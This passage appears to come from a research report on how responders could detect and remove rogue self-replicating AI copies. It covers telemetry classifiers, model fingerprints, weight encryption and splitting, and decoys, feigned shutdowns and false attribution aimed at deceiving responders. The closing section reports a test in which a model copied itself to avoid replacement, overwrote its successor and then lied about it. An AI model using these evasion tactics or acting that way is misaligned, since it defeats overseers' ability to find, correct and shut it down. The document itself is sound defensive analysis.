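A second signal helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first signal's. The provider could then investigate only the workloads that both signals flag.

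| Signals that must agree | Rogue workloads flagged | Legitimate workloads flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector alone | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| The detector and a rough signal that catches 90%, with 1% false alarms | 86 | 100 | 46% |
| The detector and an equally good, independent one | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| The detector and an equally good one that repeats half its false alarms | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |

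Adding even the rough signal cuts the number of investigations from an unmanageable number to about 190. It also lets more rogue copies through, because a copy now escapes if either signal misses it.

It matters more here that the two signals are independent than that each is accurate. A chip's power use and temperature would make a poor pair because any customer with a heavy workload raises both. Chip activity and a report of a stolen payment card would be a better pair, since a legitimate customer with a busy chip is no more likely than other legitimate customers to have a stolen card.

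Hugging Face's staff detected the July 2026 intrusion by using AI to correlate thousands of weak signals that would otherwise have been lost in the daily noise, according to Allens' *AI models broke out of a testing environment* (2026). That is encouraging, but hundreds of agents were breaking into the company's systems at the time. A copy that quietly ran inference on a rented chip would leave far fewer signals.

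False alarms accumulate over long periods of monitoring. If a provider ran the detector once a day and each day's errors were independent, a legitimate customer would have a 31% chance of at least one false alarm over a year. The provider would need to require repeated alarms before acting, or lower the false-alarm rate and miss more rogue copies on any given day.

### What researchers can tell from a workload

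*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed as an open question whether providers could use the data they already collect to recognise inference involving malicious cyberactivity. Most progress since then has been on the easier problem of telling training from inference.

Older classifiers distinguished types of AI workload with 95% accuracy, but Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high in real use. The researchers also ran most of the test workloads themselves, which probably made them more uniform than a provider's real workloads. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against customers who disguised their work.

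Rahman and Tajdari published such a test in June. They recorded nine telemetry readings a second, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on Nvidia chips. Their classifier detected 98.9% of training, with a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to detect them. The classifier worked well on most disguises it had not seen before, but it caught only 43–87% of new ones designed by someone who had studied an earlier version.

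A false-alarm rate of 3.06% would mean about 306,000 false alarms among ten million workloads. A provider could make the classifier stricter, as Rahman and Tajdari suggest, but it would still be designed to detect training. A rogue copy spends most of its time on inference, which the classifier labels benign. The classifier would help against a rogue system that tried to train itself or a successor.

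*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect training using a power meter outside the operator's control, rather than the chips' own readings. Large training runs alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use has a regular rhythm. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training from five minutes of data, with a 1% false alarm rate. Over a full day, it detected at least 87% of the best-disguised runs, with a 0.1% false alarm rate. In small-scale tests, disguised training needed 93–267% more computing to reach the same result.

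These results are encouraging for governments that want to verify limits on training, although no one has yet tried the method on a real data centre. They are much less useful against a rogue copy, because inference counts as permitted use in Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, and a copy that runs only inference would not need to disguise its workload.

Rahman and Tajdari describe WAVE, a system that identifies families of inference workload with 87–93% accuracy. Its measurements add 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. A provider could use it for spot checks at most. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* mentions another technique, GhostAccess, that recognised AI workloads from memory activity with over 99% accuracy.

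Knowing the model family would not reveal a rogue copy, because thousands of legitimate customers may run the same open-weight model. It becomes useful once responders know what they are looking for. Suppose they have found one copy running Qwen3.6-27B and believe the others do too, and that 1% of the provider's workloads use this model. If they could perfectly identify those workloads, the search would narrow from one rogue workload in 100,000 to one in 1,000. The same 95% detector would then be right in 49% of its alarms. Hiding among customers is therefore a much better defence before the first copy is found than after. (The next section covers identifying a model from its weights.)

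A harness-only replicator also leaves a trail of traffic to its model provider. The experts Bollinger and colleagues interviewed had more confidence in monitoring this traffic than in any other method. But Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that so many developers now use the same services that traffic volume alone is not a reliable sign. Only unusual scale or timing would attract attention.

The size and timing of encrypted traffic can reveal what a conversation is about. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to recognise questions about money laundering from the encrypted responses of 28 language models. They then projected the results to a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the target topic. For 17 of the models, they projected no false alarms if the classifier was strict enough to catch only 5–20% of the target conversations.

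A high headline score can be misleading. For Microsoft's GPT-4o service, the classifier scored 90.1% on a standard measure of accuracy, but only a projected 1.1% of its alarms would be real at that ratio, even if it caught just 5% of the target conversations.

The perfect results also need caution, and McDonald and Bar Or recommend a conservative reading. Their main experiment used at most 11,716 unrelated questions per model. Even if none had caused a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.026%, at 95% confidence. That would mean 2.6 false alarms for every target conversation. The classifier would catch at best a fifth of target conversations, so fewer than one alarm in ten might be real.

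The study also presents the technique as a privacy threat, and OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random padding that makes it less accurate. The study did not test whether the technique could recognise a rogue agent, whose requests would cover many topics.

### Hosts where inference stands out

A model on an office file server has few similar workloads to hide among. Suppose a company has 500 servers, none of which should be running a language model. One hosts a rogue copy, and employees have installed models on five others without permission. A rule that flagged any inference would raise six alarms, and the security team would probably want to know about the five unauthorized models too.

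Inference is also hard to miss on a machine that is normally idle. The model occupies many gigabytes of memory while loaded, and power use rises whenever it runs. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) puts the idle power of an AI data centre at 20–25% of its full power. A server with a similar ratio would use four or five times as much electricity when fully busy running a model as when idle.

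Criminals who secretly mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers have the same problem. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2019 study that detected covert mining from processor activity. Its researchers expected miners could avoid detection by mining less, but would lose income. A rogue model that limited itself to a tenth of a chip's capacity would need ten hosts to do one chip's work, and each extra host has an owner who might find it.

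Detection depends on somebody checking. A family with a slow TV box will probably restart or replace it, and few households keep records of what their devices send. Inference may be far more conspicuous on a home device than in a data centre and still go unnoticed for longer.

### Is the model too big to move unnoticed?

A model can't run on a new host until its weights are there, and Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, thinks the transfer would give most replicators away. In remarks on Palisade's experiment that Futurism quotes from The Guardian, he compared sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every hacked host to "walking through a fine china store swinging around a ball and chain". He expected the results to look far less frightening on a network with even medium monitoring. Watkins made a similar objection in Live Science, and considered it infeasible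 at present for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to replicate itself.

The size of the file depends on the number of weights and the precision with which each is stored:

size in gigabytes = billions of weights × bits per weight / 8

The transfer time in seconds is the file size in gigabytes times eight, divided by the connection speed in gigabits per second. Models usually store each weight in 16 bits, so compressing the weights to four bits cuts the file to a quarter of its size, though it often lowers quality.

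| Model | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 gigabit | At 10 gigabits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 billion weights, 16 bits | 1,000 GB | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 122 billion weights, 16 bits | 244 GB | 5.4 hours | 33 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
| O'Reilly's example | 100 GB | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 27 billion weights, 16 bits | 54 GB | 72 minutes | 7 minutes | 43 seconds |
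| 27 billion weights, 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 18 minutes | 1.8 minutes | 11 seconds |

O'Reilly's figure is close to the largest transfer in the experiment. But the smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, replicated better, and Palisade Research reports that it needed only one A100 chip. An attacker would therefore gain nothing on this task by moving the larger model. This result does not refute Watkins's point about Mythos, because a small model that replicates well may be much less capable at everything else.

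A 54-gigabyte transfer would stand out at a dental practice that normally sends two gigabytes a day, because it equals nearly a month's traffic, but it would look ordinary at a company that regularly moves AI model files. Bollinger and colleagues cite an analysis that counted 43.1 million downloads of open-weight models that people had modified to remove their safeguards, and these modified models are only a fraction of all open models. O'Reilly's objection also doesn't apply to harness-only replicators, which have no weights to move.

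Even when the transfer stands out, detecting it is more likely to help responders find the copy than to prevent it. On a one-gigabit connection, security staff would have seven minutes to notice the 54-gigabyte file and stop it. An alert that arrived an hour late would still be valuable, because network records could show which machine received the file and so help responders locate the copy.

Companies could give themselves more time by limiting how fast data can leave servers that have no reason to send large files. At 10 megabits a second, sending the 54-gigabyte model out would take 12 hours, and the four-bit version would take three.

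## Encrypting, splitting or altering model weights

A rogue AI system could make its model harder to identify by encrypting its weights, splitting them among several machines or altering them. A record of a 54-gigabyte transfer can lead responders to the machine that received the file, but it doesn't show what the file contains. Identifying the model would tell them whom to contact and what to look for on other hosts.

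### How responders recognise a model

The staff in the dentist's case could have used an exact hash to match the weights to a public model. An exact hash is a short code that a program calculates from every bit of a file, so identical files always have the same hash. With a 256-bit hash, the chance that a different file has the same one by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. Reading a one-terabyte file at a gigabyte a second takes about 17 minutes, and the staff could then have looked up the hash in a list of known models.

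A matching hash proves that two files are identical. A mismatch is only weak evidence that the models differ, because saving a model in another file format changes the hash without changing any weights.

A fingerprint is a measurable trait of a model's weights or outputs that identifies the model or its descendants. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) sorts fingerprints by whether they come from the model's weights, internal activity or answers. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) separates intrinsic fingerprints, which ordinary training leaves behind, from those a developer adds by changing the weights.

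| Method | What responders compare | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | Every bit of the file | The unencrypted file and a list of known hashes |
| Weight fingerprint | Patterns among the weights | The unencrypted weights and the suspected original |
| Activity fingerprint | Internal activity on the same prompts | Both models running, with a view of their internals |
| Output fingerprint | Answers to chosen prompts | A way to send prompts and read the replies |
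| Planted fingerprint | A mark the developer added before release | Usually prompts and replies, plus the developer's secret |

A planted fingerprint might be an odd answer to a secret question or a watermark, which is a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words. Some watermarks come from the software that picks each word and disappear when a copy runs on different software, so a mark meant to identify stolen weights has to be in the weights themselves.

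Responders' choice of method depends on their access to the model. With a frozen disk, they could use any of these methods. *AttnDiff* (2026), for example, describes an owner who compares a seized model with the original by examining how each relates the words of a prompt to one another. If responders can only exchange messages with a server abroad, they can examine only the model's outputs.

### What encryption protects

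Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it. Encrypted weights look like random data, so their hash matches no known model and they have no usable fingerprint. Encryption alone isn't suspicious either, because many legitimate customers encrypt their files.

Responders can delete encrypted weights without decrypting them. For example, a provider that knows an account is fraudulent can wipe its disks. Encryption does more to hinder the search for further copies, because a provider can't check encrypted disks for a known model.

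The system also has to keep the key somewhere. If the key is on the same disk, investigators may find it. If it is on another machine, the encrypted copies all depend on that machine. Suppose ten encrypted copies are in storage and responders have a 95% chance of removing each one, so that at least one survives 40% of the time. If all ten need a key from one machine, which responders also have a 95% chance of removing, the chance that a usable copy survives is

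0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02

Even if encryption made the stored files impossible to find, the chance could not exceed 5%. Keeping the key in several places would raise that limit, but responders who found the key in any one of them could read every copy.

A model normally has to be in readable form to run. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that during ordinary inference the weights, prompts and replies are unencrypted in the host's memory and on the connections between its chips. Anyone with enough control over the machine, or physical access to it, can read them. Responders who find a running copy may therefore learn more by saving the machine's memory before switching it off. The dentist's provider froze only the disk, which would not have preserved a key held in memory.

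Confidential computing, the hardware protection described in the previous section, keeps the weights encrypted even in memory and on those connections. *Confidential LLM Inference* measured a 4–8% loss of output on H100 chips. At Nebius's price of $4.50 an hour, an 8% loss raises the effective price to only $4.89.

The hardware is a bigger obstacle than the price. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) describes a setup with a suitable AI chip, a processor that can isolate a virtual machine, and a cloud service that supports both. A hijacked TV box has none of these, and an old office server probably has none either. A system that relied on confidential computing would mostly run on machines rented from large cloud companies, which could still switch it off.

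### Splitting a model among several hosts

A language model consists of layers, each of which processes the output of the one before, so several machines can each hold a few layers and pass their output to the next machine. In Anthropic's experiment with Android TV boxes, each of the 15 boxes held two layers, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic* adds that each box had 4 gigabytes of memory. Police who seized one box would have a fifteenth of the model's layers, too few to run it. The fragment would not match a hash of the complete file, though a developer could prepare for this by keeping a hash of every layer.

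Splitting slows a model down because every token has to pass through the whole chain of hosts. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training models over the public internet, gives typical round-trip delays of tens to hundreds of milliseconds. If each pass between hosts takes 50 milliseconds and each token needs 15 passes, a 200-token reply takes at least two and a half minutes, however fast the chips are. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Petals, a system that divides models among volunteers' computers, runs a model with 176 billion weights at about one step a second. The TV boxes ran at 0.39 tokens a second. A chain can work on several tasks at once, which may raise its total output, but an agent that has to read one reply before taking its next action would still be slow.

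A chain also stops if any link is missing. If a model has m parts on separate hosts, and each host is available a fraction a of the time, independently of the others, then

P(model runs) = aᵐ

If a model is split into 15 parts that are each independently available 95% of the time, all 15 are available at once only about 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵). The same model on a single host would be available 95% of the time.

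Redundancy can repair this. If h interchangeable hosts hold each part, the part is missing only when all of them are down at once, so

P(model runs) = (1 − (1 − a)ʰ)ᵐ

| Arrangement | Hosts | Share of time the model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model on one host | 1 | 95% |
| 15 parts, one host each | 15 | 46% |
| Two separate chains of 15 | 30 | 71% |
| 15 parts, two interchangeable hosts each | 30 | 96% |
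| 15 parts, three interchangeable hosts each | 45 | 99.8% |

Thirty hosts are far more reliable as interchangeable pairs than as two separate chains, because a host in one chain can't replace a lost host in the other. But pairing requires software that detects a lost host and reroutes its work. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023) introduced such a method for Petals, and *Go With The Flow* (2025) did something similar for training. A substitute host also lacks the lost host's stored intermediate results, so the system has to recalculate them or keep spare copies. Even with these measures, thirty machines run the model only slightly more reliably than one large machine would.

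Redundancy is less useful than the table suggests, because responders don't remove machines at random. Suppose they have a 10% chance of finding each host. With one host for each of the 15 parts, they have a 79% chance of finding at least one and stopping the model. With two, they have to find both hosts of the same part, and the chance falls to 14%. But they now have a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 30 machines, and any machine they find has been exchanging data with the hosts of neighbouring parts. Investigators can follow those connections along the chain, as they did with the neighbour lists in peer-to-peer botnets.

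### What survives when the weights change

Changing one weight changes a file's hash completely. Many lawful users change the hash without meaning to hide anything when they fine-tune models (train them further on new material), quantize them (store each weight with fewer bits), prune them (remove some weights) or merge several into one.

These changes usually leave much of the original structure in place. Fine-tuning mostly adjusts a model that a far longer training run has already shaped. Tong et al. found in *SeedPrints* that even the random numbers from which training starts leave a trace that persists through later training.

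Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, built a fingerprint from this structure. A layer contains several tables of weights, each of which amplifies some patterns in its input more than others. Numbers called eigenvalues measure the strength of this effect. The method takes the k largest eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₖ, compares each with the next largest, λ₀, and calculates

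α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λᵢ / λ₀)

If the three largest eigenvalues are 8, 4 and 2 and the next is 1, α is 1 + 3 / (2.08 + 1.39 + 0.69), or about 1.72. Doubling every weight multiplies every eigenvalue by four, so the ratios and α stay the same. The method then checks whether α rises and falls from layer to layer in the same order in two models. A similarity of 1 means the order is identical.

The researchers used this method and several others to compare Llama-2-7B with its descendants and with unrelated models. The figures for merging come from a separate merged model and three of its components.

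| Comparison | Weights, number by number | Internal activity | Spectral fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six fine-tuned versions | 0.93–0.99 | 0.14–0.99 | 0.97–0.99 |
| A merged model and its components | 0.99 | 0.89–0.93 | 0.80–0.87 |
| A version with 70% of its weights removed | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Six unrelated models | 0.01–0.27 | 0.13–0.18 | 0.60–0.92 |

The number-by-number comparison looks best here, but its score fell to zero after a change that left the model's outputs the same. The spectral fingerprint survived that change, but it gave one unrelated model, the original LLaMA-7B, a score of 0.92, higher than any of the merged model's real relatives. No single cut-off would therefore separate all the related models from the unrelated ones.

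Responders would do better to combine methods, because one can recognize an altered copy that another misses. The activity comparison scored one fine-tuned version at 0.14, as low as an unrelated model, while the spectral fingerprint scored it at 0.99. For the heavily pruned version, the activity comparison gave the high score and the spectral fingerprint gave the low one.

The spectral fingerprint did well at a slightly easier task, assigning 126 of 128 altered models to the right one of eight families. Most of the confusion was between closely related families. But the fingerprint always chose the nearest of the eight, so it would have assigned a family even to a model that belonged to none of them. An investigator needs a test that can also report that a model matches no known family.

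*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a way to calculate a p-value for the hypothesis that two models were trained independently. The method simulates versions of one model that could equally well have come from an independent start, then counts how many resemble the suspect model at least as closely as the real one does. If none of 999 does, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. The tests identified every related pair among 210 pairs of open-weight models, even when one of the pair had gone through long fine-tuning. P-values also let a provider estimate how many false matches a large search would produce. A provider that checked a million unrelated files at a threshold of 1 in 1,000 would expect about a thousand.

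A version of the test that matches internal activity can examine individual parts of a model and was designed to withstand deliberate alteration, so it might help police who had only one TV box. The spectral fingerprint would not help them, because with only two layers to compare, the order can only match or be reversed.

Other recent results are mostly good. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AWM*, report perfect scores at telling a model's descendants from unrelated models, in under 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card. *FNF* (2026) reports that patterns of internal activity still identify a model after pruning and changes to its architecture. But *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that two older weight-based fingerprints became clearly weaker on some heavily fine-tuned models, while the score of its own fingerprint stayed close to 1. Researchers usually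 get the best results from their own method, so these comparisons are better evidence of the rival methods' weaknesses than of the new methods' strengths.

Weight fingerprints have already been used in a real dispute. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) used the spread of the weights in each layer to argue that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B instead of training it from scratch. The spectral fingerprint later gave that pair a similarity of 0.91, compared with 0.30 or less for three other candidates. The two results agree, but both methods summarise the same weights and could share a mistake.

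### Deliberate disguise

Most of these tests used changes that people make for ordinary reasons. A system that altered its weights to be unrecognisable would be harder to identify, but it would also have to remain capable. *SELF* (2025) describes fine-tuning meant to change a model's fingerprint. The model's performance deteriorated significantly while the fingerprint was still close to the original. This is one method, tested by its inventors on one model, but it shows that disguising a model can make it less capable. Fine-tuning is also a form of training, which is easier to detect than inference.

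A system could train a new model to imitate the original, so that the two share no weights. This would take much more computing, and the new model might be less capable.

Output fingerprints have done much worse against deliberate attack. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, defeated eight of ten published schemes on every test prompt and the other two on 94% and 65%, while keeping the models useful. (Their abstract claims a complete bypass of all ten.)

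The result matters most when responders can reach a copy only by sending it messages. The study assumed that a hostile host ran the service and that the model's owner could only ask it questions. Responders who have seized the weights can run the model on their own machines, where nobody else controls its inputs or outputs, and can also use weight fingerprints.

Designers have tried to make planted fingerprints tougher. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) tested a watermark on three small models. After fine-tuning, the watermark still worked every time, while one older scheme worked at most 40% of the time and another never worked. The watermark also survived paraphrasing of the output. A similar watermark held out best against the attacks by Nasery and colleagues but still failed on 65% of prompts, so a fingerprint that survives every attack its designers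 tested may still fail against a new one.

*From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) uses error correction instead. Its method stores an identity in the model as a string of bits, with enough redundancy to recover the string from answers to ordinary questions even if some bits have changed. A simple version would store each bit three times and take the majority. If an alteration flipped 10% of the stored bits at random, only 2.8% of the recovered bits would be wrong, but the model would have to store three times as many bits.

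People who leak models or pass them off as their own have sometimes been caught with much simpler checks. Nasery and colleagues mention Llama3-V, which was released in 2024 without credit to the model it came from. Its creators eventually withdrew it after members of the public compared the two models' outputs. The same year, an anonymous user uploaded miqu-1-70b, which turned out to be a company's leaked internal model.

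### When the model is public

Identifying the model is most useful if few people are allowed to have it. Suppose a search finds every copy of a particular model and makes no mistakes. If R of those copies are rogue and M are lawful, then

P(a matching copy is rogue) = R / (R + M)

If a private model is stolen from its developer, almost no lawful copies exist outside the developer and its partners, so a fingerprint match on a stranger's server is nearly conclusive evidence of an unauthorized copy. If an open-weight model has 10,000 lawful copies and 20 rogue ones, a match has a 0.2% chance of being rogue. A better fingerprint wouldn't raise that figure, which already assumes the fingerprint makes no errors. A fingerprint that the developer plants in the model has the same limitation if it is in the file that everybody downloads.

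The case where the weights are public is also more realistic at present. Air and colleagues' agents made copies that all ran open weights, and the researchers note that the smaller models would fit on consumer hardware.

To tell a rogue copy from a lawful one, responders need something that only the rogue copies have, such as their harness files, stored notes or a shared account. Altered weights can serve the same purpose. If an agent fine-tunes a public model once and makes all its later copies from the new file, the file's hash will not match any on a public list, which protects the agent until responders find one copy. They can then use that hash to identify the other copies, because no lawful user has any reason to have the file. The agent could avoid this by altering each copy separately, but every alteration would take computing power and might damage the model.

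A provider can check files against that hash only if it is able and allowed to read them. But responders can also publish the hash, so that companies can search their own machines for the file without showing anyone else what is on those machines. Antivirus software can find known malware in the same way.

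## Deceiving the people who carry out a takedown

A rogue system could mislead companies about whether they have searched their machines thoroughly enough for a published hash. It could also mislead the people who switch off its hosts or investigate who started it.

| Deception | The false belief it creates | What the system has to know about responders |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy copies | "We have found it" | How they recognise a copy, and what would persuade them to stop searching |
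| Feigned shutdown | "It has stopped" | Which signs of activity they check |
| False attribution | "Somebody else did it" | Which clues they trust, and whom they already suspect |

A decoy is a copy that the system leaves where responders will find it. A redundant copy, by contrast, helps the system only if responders miss it. In the dentist's case, the agent might have left an old version of itself on the dentist's server, with notes suggesting that it had never spread. (A bluffed threat also relies on a false belief, but a later section covers it together with real threats.)

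These deceptions require more knowledge than hiding does. A copy can hide by doing very little, without knowing who might look for it. Decoys and false clues are useless unless responders find and examine them, so the system has to predict where responders will look. It could learn something about responders from published guidance and incident reports, but it would have to guess the rest, and a bad guess gives investigators new evidence.

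### Why it is hard to show that nothing is left

One running copy proves that a takedown is incomplete, but no single observation proves that it is complete. Responders can only become more confident. Let q be the chance, before a search, that a copy remains, and s the chance that the search would find it. If the search finds nothing, then

P(a copy remains | nothing found) = q(1 − s) / (q(1 − s) + 1 − q)

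Suppose responders think there is a 50% chance that a copy remains, and their search has an 80% chance of finding it if it does. If they find nothing, the chance that a copy remains falls to 17%. If a second, independent search that is equally good also finds nothing, the chance falls to 4%. Repeating the first search with the same tools might leave it near 17%, because the tools could miss the same copy for the same reason.

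Deception makes responders overestimate s, the chance that a search will find a copy if one exists. If the copy goes quiet when it notices the search, s might be only 30%, while responders still assume it is 80%. When the search finds nothing, they will put the chance that a copy remains at 17%, but it is actually 41%.

### Estimating how many copies nobody has found

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Responders could use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of copies of the AI. Two teams would search independently before anyone deleted any copies, because the second team could not find copies that the first had already deleted.

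Suppose one team finds 60 copies, the other finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The first team has then found 30 of the second team's 50 copies, or 60%. If it has also found 60% of all the copies, the total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each team found and m is the number on both lists. Together the teams have found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different copies, which leaves about 20 unseen. Chance alone makes this figure uncertain. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 84 to 115 copies in all, so between 4 and 35 could be unseen.

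The method assumes that the searches are independent, that every copy is equally easy to find and that everything on the lists is a real copy. The table shows what happens when a system with the same 100 copies adds decoys or better-hidden copies.

| What the system adds | Team 1 finds | Team 2 finds | On both lists | Estimated unseen | Real copies unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
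| 40 conspicuous decoys, which both teams find | 100 | 90 | 70 | 9 | 20 |
| 40 short-lived decoys, of which each team finds a different 20 | 80 | 70 | 30 | 67 | 20 |
| 100 stored copies that neither team can detect | 60 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 120 |

Conspicuous decoys increase the overlap between the teams' lists, so the teams appear more thorough than they are and may stop too soon. Short-lived decoys reduce the overlap and would send responders after dozens of copies that don't exist, which wastes time but gives them no reason to stop. The stored copies are the most dangerous because they don't change the teams' results at all.

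If every copy is equally hard to find, the method becomes too imprecise to be useful, though in principle it isn't badly biased. Suppose each team finds only ten of the 100 copies. About a third of the time, the lists will have no copies in common and the formula will give no estimate. One shared copy gives an estimate of 100, and two give an estimate of 50.

Records that the system cannot edit would help investigators find hidden copies and recognize decoys. If network operators' logs show that 130 machines received the file and the teams have found 80 of them, there are 50 addresses left to check, however well the copies there are hidden. A working copy also usually leaves traces with other companies, such as chip use, payments and traffic, whereas an idle decoy leaves little except files that the system wrote itself. The system could make decoys more convincing by running them, but 40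 decoys on rented H100s would cost $4,320 a day at Nebius's price, and each one would give investigators another account and set of connections to trace.

### Pretending to be switched off

Malware has faked a shutdown before. In 2015, researchers at the security firm AVG discovered PowerOffHijack, spyware for Android phones. When the owner of an infected phone tried to turn it off, the spyware showed the usual shutdown animation and the screen went black. But the phone stayed on, and the spyware could still make calls, send messages and take photos.

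Trend Micro's *Android Trojan That Fakes Shutdown Traced to Fake Google Service App* reports about 10,000 affected phones, most of them in China. The spyware worked only on older versions of Android and needed full control of the operating system. It relied on people judging whether a phone is off by looking at the screen. Removing the battery defeated it, but Trend Micro notes that this is impractical for many owners and phones.

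The equivalent for a rogue AI system would be a hijacked office server that showed the model as stopped while it was still running. This might fool an owner who checked only the server's own list of programs. It would be much less likely to fool a cloud provider, which can stop a rented machine without relying on any program inside it.

A power meter or a separate router would also show the owner that the model was still running. For a harness-only replicator, the model provider's records would show whether requests were still arriving.

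None of these records would reveal a copy that has really stopped but will restart later. To find the stored file and whatever would restart it, responders have to examine the disk, preferably by connecting it to a clean computer.

### Planting false clues

In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer attacked computers at the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Its file-wiping component resembled the work of Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. Microsoft's programming tools usually leave a hidden record in a program, called a Rich header, that lists the tools used to build it. According to Securelist, the research site of the security firm Kaspersky, the wiper's Rich header was identical to one in earlier Lazarus malware.

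But the header did not match the rest of the program. It listed tools from a much older version of Microsoft's software than the one that produced the code, and the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when the older version came out. Kaspersky's researchers concluded that somebody copied the header from the Lazarus malware. They also found another version of the wiper, apparently built just after the attack on hotels in Pyeongchang, with a header that looked genuine. The attackers were probably in a hurry and forgot to fake it.

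Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) mentions another inconsistency. The North Korean attacks had always protected their malware's operations with passwords of more than 30 characters, but Olympic Destroyer used "123".

The attackers had to know that researchers knew about Rich headers and would treat a match as evidence. Securelist calls this a gamble. It partly failed, because Kaspersky thought the match seemed too good to be true and held back from naming Lazarus. But it still took up researchers' time. Kaspersky noticed the match on 13 February, and Axios reported the explanation more than three weeks later, on 8 March.

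How much a clue is worth depends on how easily somebody else could have planted it. Suppose investigators think there is a 30% chance that group A was responsible. A certain clue would appear in 80% of A's attacks and, by coincidence, in 2% of attacks by others. Finding it raises the chance that A was responsible to

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.02) = 94%

If other attackers would plant the clue 20% of the time, the figure is only 63%. Investigators who ignore possible forgery will therefore be far too confident.

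Shared code is weak evidence that two attacks came from the same attacker, even when nobody means to deceive. Cisco Talos, another security research group, notes that unrelated attackers may take code from the same source. Likewise, investigators who find an open-weight model on a hijacked server learn almost nothing about who started it.

Attackers also control the clues inside their malware. Olympic Destroyer's false header failed because the attackers had not changed the rest of the malware to match, which a more careful forger might have done. Account, payment and login records are harder to fake consistently because several companies hold them. They can still point to an innocent person, as the cloud bill initially pointed to the dentist, so investigators have to compare them. A login from an address the dentist had never used would be a reason to look further.

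### What uncertain attribution does to a government

False attribution could matter far more if a government acted on it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times from spring 2025. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts, played members of a White House committee that advises the president on national security.

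In the first part of the exercise, a cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. The participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
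| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI agent | Cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. A false clue pointing to China could therefore both delay an investigation and deprive responders of the cooperation they would need for a worldwide takedown.

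Participants also looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Isolating a data centre would hinder a rogue AI running there even if officials wrongly blamed China. But participants said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action.

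In the second part, set a week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The designers had decided when to reveal this, so the exercise shows how officials might react when they are unsure who is responsible, but not whether an AI system could cause that uncertainty. Participants wanted the government to be able to quickly capture and analyse copies of such an agent and trace its origin or owner. They noted that the government would depend on the owners of affected networks for much of the information. Those owners' records are the kind of evidence that would be hardest for a rogue system to falsify everywhere at once.

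### Do AI systems lie about what they have done?

In 2024, Apollo Research tested whether AI models would deceive people in pursuit of a goal. In one scenario (Salib, 2025, *Rogue AI Moves Three Steps Closer*), a model had the goal of promoting renewable energy worldwide. A user asked it to analyse some data, and the files included an internal message indicating that the company prioritised profit from its existing energy infrastructure and would replace the model with one that shared this aim.

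The model wrote in what it took to be a private log that it could copy itself to the new server and overwrite its replacement. It then ran code to do so. When a user confronted it, the model replied that it was not sure what had happened and could not copy itself to other systems. According to its log, it expected that admitting what it had done might lead people to find another way to shut it down. The models most prone to such behaviour behaved this way 10–15% of the time.

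In a real takedown, this lie might stop responders from looking for a second copy, but checking the commands the model had run would expose it. The scenario shows that a model can invent a plausible denial, which is much easier than deceiving an investigator who has the server's records.

Critics objected that many of the prompts invited misbehavior, because they told the model to make sure it achieved its goal in the long term and added that nothing else mattered. Salib replies that this wording gave the models no hints about how to deceive anyone. The models also did all the same things without it, though less often. He accepts that the tests don't show how likely a model is to go rogue without such prompting.

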